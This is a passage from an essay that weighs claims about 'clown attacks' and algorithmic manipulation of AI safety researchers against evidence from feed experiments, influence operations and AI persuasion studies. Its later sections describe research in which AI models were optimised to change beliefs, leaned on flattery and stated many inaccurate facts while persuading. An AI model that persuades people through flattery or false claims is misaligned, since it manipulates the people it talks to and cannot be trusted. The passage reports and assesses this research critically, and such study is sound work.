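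Together, these results are consistent with people keeping their opinions but being careful about what they say. trevor could use this to support his argument, since silence can do harm even when people can still think the idea. If enough people keep quiet, an idea can disappear from a profession's conversation without anyone changing their mind, and newcomers will never hear a respectable person defend it.

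### Do experts behave differently?

These experiments mostly tested students and members of the public, but trevor is worried about researchers and officials. The best evidence on experts comes from peer review. In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and a little-known junior colleague. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only the colleague's, and some neither. Of those who wrote a review, 23% recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw the colleague's.

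So an author's status affects experts' judgment too, and these gaps are far larger than any in the studies of radical flanks. Reviewers judged the same work much more harshly when an obscure person seemed to have written it. But they still read it at length and explained why they disliked it. An unknown economist is also not a clown, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would treat a paper from someone they found ridiculous.

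### States that have tried it

Governments have tried to discredit movements by association. Between 1956 and 1971, the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of secret programmes against domestic political groups. In July 1968, its headquarters sent field offices a list of suggestions for use against the New Left, the student protest movement. One was to print leaflets with photographs of campus leaders, using "the most obnoxious pictures". Another recommended cartoons and anonymous letters, on the grounds that ridicule was among the bureau's most potent weapons. No other document is likely to come much closer to describing a clown attack, and the intent to discredit the movement is clear.

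FBI field offices reported their successes to the same headquarters that had asked for them, so their reports are weak evidence that the tactic worked. The New Left did fall apart within a few years, but it was also feuding internally, and the draft, which had drawn people to its marches, was ending. trevor thinks an attacker runs almost no risk of exposure, but the FBI was exposed. Burglars stole files from one of its Pennsylvania offices in 1971 and gave them to the press, and a Senate committee later published much of the rest.

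A more recent example comes from Britain. In February 2014 *The Intercept* published training slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, from the Joint Threat Research Intelligence Group, a unit of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The slides described how to discredit a target by changing their photos on social networks, writing a blog posing as one of their victims, and emailing their colleagues and neighbours. They show what the unit was prepared to do to individuals, but not that these tactics worked or that anyone used them to make an idea look foolish.

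The Pentagon's use of fake UFO evidence fits trevor's theory better. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that an Air Force colonel in the 1980s gave doctored photographs of UFOs to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada. The officer, by then retired, later told Pentagon investigators that he had been on an official mission to hide the testing of stealth aircraft. Anyone who then described a strange aircraft over the desert would sound like a crank. Again, the intent is clear, but nobody measured the result. The trick may have helped protect the aircraft, but it also helped make Area 51 famous.

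### The lab leak

trevor says the obvious importance of the lab-leak hypothesis, his favourite example, "was simply killed". Public opinion did nothing of the kind.

- In March 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 29% of Americans thought the virus had been made in a laboratory, most of them believing it was deliberate.
- In June 2021 a poll by *Politico* and Harvard found that 52% thought it had leaked from one.
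- In early 2023 a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that 66% thought it definitely or probably true that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory.

The questions differ, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the idea did not become unthinkable. For part of this time, Facebook removed posts about it. In February 2021 the company added the claim that Covid-19 was man-made to its list of false claims to remove, and on 26 May it dropped the rule, citing new investigations into the virus's origin. A few weeks later, a majority of Americans believed in a leak.

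The behaviour of scientists fits trevor's claim better. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Public debate between experts stayed muted for about a year, until 18 scientists wrote in *Science* in May 2021 that a natural origin and a lab accident both remained viable explanations. One of them, the molecular biologist Alina Chan, told NBC News that colleagues had not wanted to call for an investigation because they feared being associated with Donald Trump and helping racists.

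This is the pattern trevor describes, in the kind of people he worries about. But these scientists must have had the thought to keep quiet about it, and nobody needed to plant a clown to discredit it. Trump talked about the laboratory because he wanted to blame China, and the people who did most to make the idea disreputable were eminent scientists writing in a famous journal. Trump's support and the eminent scientists' criticism came at the same time, and no experiment can now separate their effects on the idea's reputation.

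Experts have since discussed the question openly and, unlike the public, most favour a natural origin. In a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey published in 2024, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists gave a natural origin an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and, since January 2025, the CIA do so with low confidence. Four other agencies leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence, in an assessment declassified in 2023. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization said the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory because China had not shared the necessary data.

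### AI risk in 2026

AI safety has since had unwelcome allies of its own. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about AI's threat to human existence. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, according to Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

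People who follow AI closely were quick to do the same. Many others were delighted. Instagram users asked where to contribute to a bail fund, some under their full names, which suggests they weren't afraid of the association. The attack prompted self-criticism within AI safety. Transformer argued that it may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a broad movement that could direct people's anger into politics.

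The movement has also pushed out an embarrassing advocate of its own. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language. Alexander's theory predicts that a group will defend its weak men, but this group quickly dropped one. If Simpson and colleagues are right to expect that moderates gain more when they openly distance themselves from radicals, this was also good tactics.

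Polls give no clear sign that low-status supporters have tainted the cause of AI safety. An NBC News poll in 2026 found that voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In a 2025 Seismic poll, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its worries about AI. That ranking isn't evidence that people are ashamed to worry about extinction, since they may just care more about their jobs and their children.

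The opponents quoted in Transformer also describe AI safety as a rich and secretive faction, whereas trevor would predict that they would call its supporters fools. The investor Marc Andreessen calls warnings about AI "propaganda" and blames "unaccountable dark money". A former Biden official told *Politico* that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists are "the devil". Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, does fear something like trevor's ambient clowns. He thinks a badly run popular movement could make AI safety lose its expert credibility and the vague public support it now has. So far, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known eccentric, has not driven away every politician. A LessWrong reader cast him as the movement's clown in 2023, but Senator Bernie Sanders met him in February 2026 at the Berkeley offices of Yudkowsky's institute.

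## Can such manipulation be automated and aimed at elites?

Even if foolish advocates do less harm to an idea than trevor thinks, platforms might have found other ways to steer people. This is the larger claim of *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*. It depends on an algorithm being able to discover tricks that no psychologist has thought of. The claim is easier to judge now than in 2023 because researchers have since published experiments on real feeds and compared AI models with skilled human persuaders.

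### What a bandit learns

The multi-armed bandit gets its name from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of them wants to find the one that pays best without wasting too many coins on the rest. On a news feed, a simple version works like this:

1. The platform prepares several mixes of posts and picks a reward it can record, such as whether a user comes back the next day.
2. It shows each mix to some users at random and works out what share of them return.
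3. It then gives nine users in ten the best mix so far. The tenth gets a mix at random, in case another one is better.
4. It updates the averages after every visit. A mix that did well by luck now gets more traffic, so its average tends to fall and another mix can overtake it.

This procedure only finds things that raise the reward. A platform can easily record clicks and return visits but not beliefs, so to change beliefs it would have to survey its users or infer what they think from their behaviour.

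trevor's *Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* discusses a post telling users that their feed simply reflects what they click on. An algorithm from the late 2000s could learn to promote the post because people who saw it came back more often, and those people would also come to think that feeds are harmless. This is a plausible way for a feed to change opinions by accident.

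Changing a specific opinion on purpose is harder, and another of his hypothetical examples shows why. Attackers want people to put less effort into AI safety, and their algorithm has found that posts in the style of Ayn Rand make people less active in altruistic communities. But within AI safety, the posts also make people nihilistic and the community fills up with clever bad actors, which the algorithm missed because it was measuring activity.

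### Three hundred people are a small sample

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many people an experiment needs:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here n is the number of people in each of two groups, p is the share who would do something anyway, and d is the change the experimenter wants to detect. An experiment of this size will catch a real effect of size d four times in five, and will raise a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. (The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from those two error rates.)

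Suppose 5% of users click on a certain kind of post, and an attacker wants to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. The attacker needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001², or 760,000, people per group. A large platform has enough users. The AI safety community, which trevor puts at about 300 full-time people, would provide two groups of 150. If half of them would support a pause in AI development anyway, the attacker could reliably detect only changes of about 16 percentage points or more, which is a larger effect than most campaigns could hope to produce.

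An attacker can get more data from 300 people by measuring each of them many times. According to trevor, people in the community scroll past nearly a thousand posts a day, which would produce hundreds of thousands of observations. These would help a great deal with studying clicks and pauses in scrolling, but much less with studying views on pausing AI development, because measuring one person's opinion a thousand times gives less information than measuring a thousand people's opinions.

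The attacker would therefore have to learn from the general public and apply the results to researchers. trevor thinks this would work because human weaknesses are fairly consistent, and because the attacker could experiment on people who resemble the target. His evidence for this consistency is the power of clown attacks, which is disputed. And in his own Ayn Rand example, a technique learned on one population has a different effect on another. Studies of persuasion, described below, support him better, because the same methods work on many kinds of people.

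### Experiments on real feeds

For a week in 2012, Facebook ran an experiment of roughly the size in the example above, hiding some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. The results, published in 2014, showed that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. So a platform can detect very small effects, but the experiment did not find a large one, and the researchers measured the words people typed, not how they felt.

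Later studies looked at politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in place of the algorithmic one and found no detectable change in their political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. The researchers paid American X users to stick to one type of feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. Those who switched the other way, from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, became 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not change.

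Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. This complicates trevor's advice to leave the feeds, since some of the influence may last after people stop using them. However, nobody in the experiment had to leave X altogether.

The result is also the best evidence so far that a feed changed opinions on the war in Ukraine, one of the two subjects of trevor's 95% prediction. But he predicted deliberate steering, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone at X intended this outcome. The algorithmic feed also made people use the site more, so a company that cared only about engagement might have chosen it.

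*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the kind of tampering trevor describes. For a week, 1,256 users of X used a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. When the extension pushed these posts down, people's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and when it added more of them, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

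trevor could fairly cite this as proof that someone can alter a feed, and its readers, without being noticed. Yet reposts, likes and time on the site showed no significant change. A bandit that was rewarded for engagement would have had little reason to keep either version of the feed. The researchers found the effect because they had a hypothesis, based on earlier work in political science, and because they asked people how they felt. They also did it without X's help, so running such experiments takes less power than trevor supposes.

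### AI models as persuaders

The closest published system to the one trevor describes works through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had AI models argue with British adults about politics and asked the adults for their opinions before and after. They used 56,283 of these conversations to train a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

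This system optimised directly for belief, which a feed cannot easily do. It made openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and leading commercial ones about 0.6 points more persuasive. The persuasive effect of a small open model rose from roughly 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model, so this kind of persuasion is not limited to companies that, as trevor puts it, "buy servers by the acre".

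The training made the open models include more factual claims, about one extra per conversation. It did not uncover a strange new weakness in the mind. Asking a model to use facts and evidence also worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The facts were often wrong, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The training was open to whatever changes minds, and what worked was mostly arguments that sounded well informed. But this search was much smaller than the one trevor imagines, and a larger one might turn up something odder.

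Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, even though some versions of the system were given a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and nine facts about their background and politics. This fits Nate Showell's doubts about targeted advertising, though platforms hold richer data and the experiment did not use scrolling speed or facial expressions. The result also supports trevor's argument in one respect, because if general arguments work nearly as well as tailored ones, an attacker can try to persuade researchers without first collecting data on them.

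The models have quickly become more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. Less than a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

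AI models now out-persuade experts too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write as slowly and briefly as a person. Debaters who spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them improved by only one point, which could be chance.

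These details matter for trevor's scenario, in which Amazon's executives learn from data and then bluff Anthropic's staff face to face. An AI's advantage in text seems to come from how much information it can produce quickly, and people who practised against the AI gained little of that advantage. However, the executives would know secrets about their targets, which the debaters did not.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their opinions and the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. An attacker who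 trained a system to change opinions and then used it to make people act could easily pick the wrong technique.

All of these participants were in paid studies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear how willing people would be to have such long, fact-filled conversations outside an experiment.

### Are experts harder to move?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI can change the minds of senior officials or AI researchers. The closest is a study by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model. The reply rates differed by only 2%. Legislators' offices evidently mistook many of GPT-3's emails for human ones,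 but a reply doesn't show that a legislator was persuaded.

Evidence from other people is mixed on whether knowledge protects against AI persuasion. In the debating experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among listeners who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that people with less investment expertise moved further towards an AI's advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people who like thinking hard were best at resisting an AI, while people's own ratings of their expertise did not predict resistance. Knowledge may give some protection, but a participant who knows about a subject is still very different from someone who works on it for a living.

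Jones and colleagues' main result is more worrying for researchers. People discussed science and logic questions with an AI assistant that was always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the always-right one. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant was more persuasive, at 48% to 38%. Flattery was the tactic most closely correlated with successful persuasion.

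AI safety researchers often work on questions whose answers they will not learn for years, if ever. If they rely on AI assistants during a slow takeoff, there is better evidence for the danger of this kind of misplaced trust than for anything trevor says about scrolling curves. He also says that general awareness of the risk is not enough to protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested this by showing some participants a short warning before they talked to an AI that was trying to persuade them, and found that the warning helped.

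Attackers may have good reasons to ignore experts and target the public. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models elites as the persuaders and the public as the target. An elite needs a majority for whatever policy it wants, but doesn't know which policy it will want later. Moving opinion costs more the further it has to go. The elite therefore benefits from keeping the public split near 50–50, where a small push produces a majority either way, and it moves opinion there faster when persuasion is cheaper. If two rival elites take turns in power, each also has a reason to push opinion so far that the other can't easily win it back. The model describes incentives and doesn't test whether persuasion works, but the operations that investigators have uncovered do mostly target the public.

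### Operations that came to light

One exception is GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that comes closer than any other known case to what trevor fears. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described a cache of its internal documents. GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 American political figures and thought leaders. It also planned to use AI to tailor propaganda to its audience and adjust it as people responded. Press reports on the documents described campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but none against the Americans in the files, and GoLaxy denied the accounts of its work. The documents are good evidence that someone wants to aim such a system at elites, but much weaker evidence that the system works, since a company has reasons to exaggerate what it can do.

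Others have targeted officials with simpler methods. In May 2025 the FBI warned that people were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior US officials. The next month, an impostor using an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. These schemes are a form of fraud, made more convincing by imitating an important person's voice.

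Propagandists also seem to prefer respectable messengers to clowns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. They hired local people who apparently believed the work was genuine, and these employees, rather than AI, produced much of the published research. The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles (*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned Russian accounts that were promoting a self-described "expert community" (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, OpenAI, 2026).

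The unwitting employees fit trevor's idea of human conduits quite well. But all three operations tried to make ideas look more respectable, which is the opposite of a clown attack.

None of these cases shows an algorithm discovering a manipulation technique, which trevor's central claim requires. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russians used ChatGPT partly to write updates for their bosses. In 2025 OpenAI said most bad actors were adding AI to old methods to work faster, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own products, so its reports could easily miss a secret programme inside a platform or an intelligence agency. And trevor admits he can't know what a bandit algorithm would discover without running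 one on data he doesn't have.

No one has published evidence of a covert campaign against AI safety advocates. Leading the Future, a political committee that AI investors and executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, openly campaigns against politicians who want stricter AI laws. It buys advertisements and discloses its donors, so its existence doesn't support trevor's claim about hidden manipulation.

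There has been covert activity in the wider debate about AI, but on the critics' side. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write posts attacking American data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes what it calls a novel tactic, in which invented people encouraged a real influencer who criticised the US. This is close to trevor's idea of choosing who voices a message, though nothing suggests that the tactic was generated by an algorithm.

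The campaigns do not seem to have persuaded many people, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), but they may have hurt the cause they supported. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the report to help Republicans and supporters of AI who blame foreign meddling for the opposition to data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an obvious interest in that argument. Much as in a clown attack, Americans who object to a data centre near their homes now have an embarrassing ally, but the Chinese operators were apparently trying to help them.
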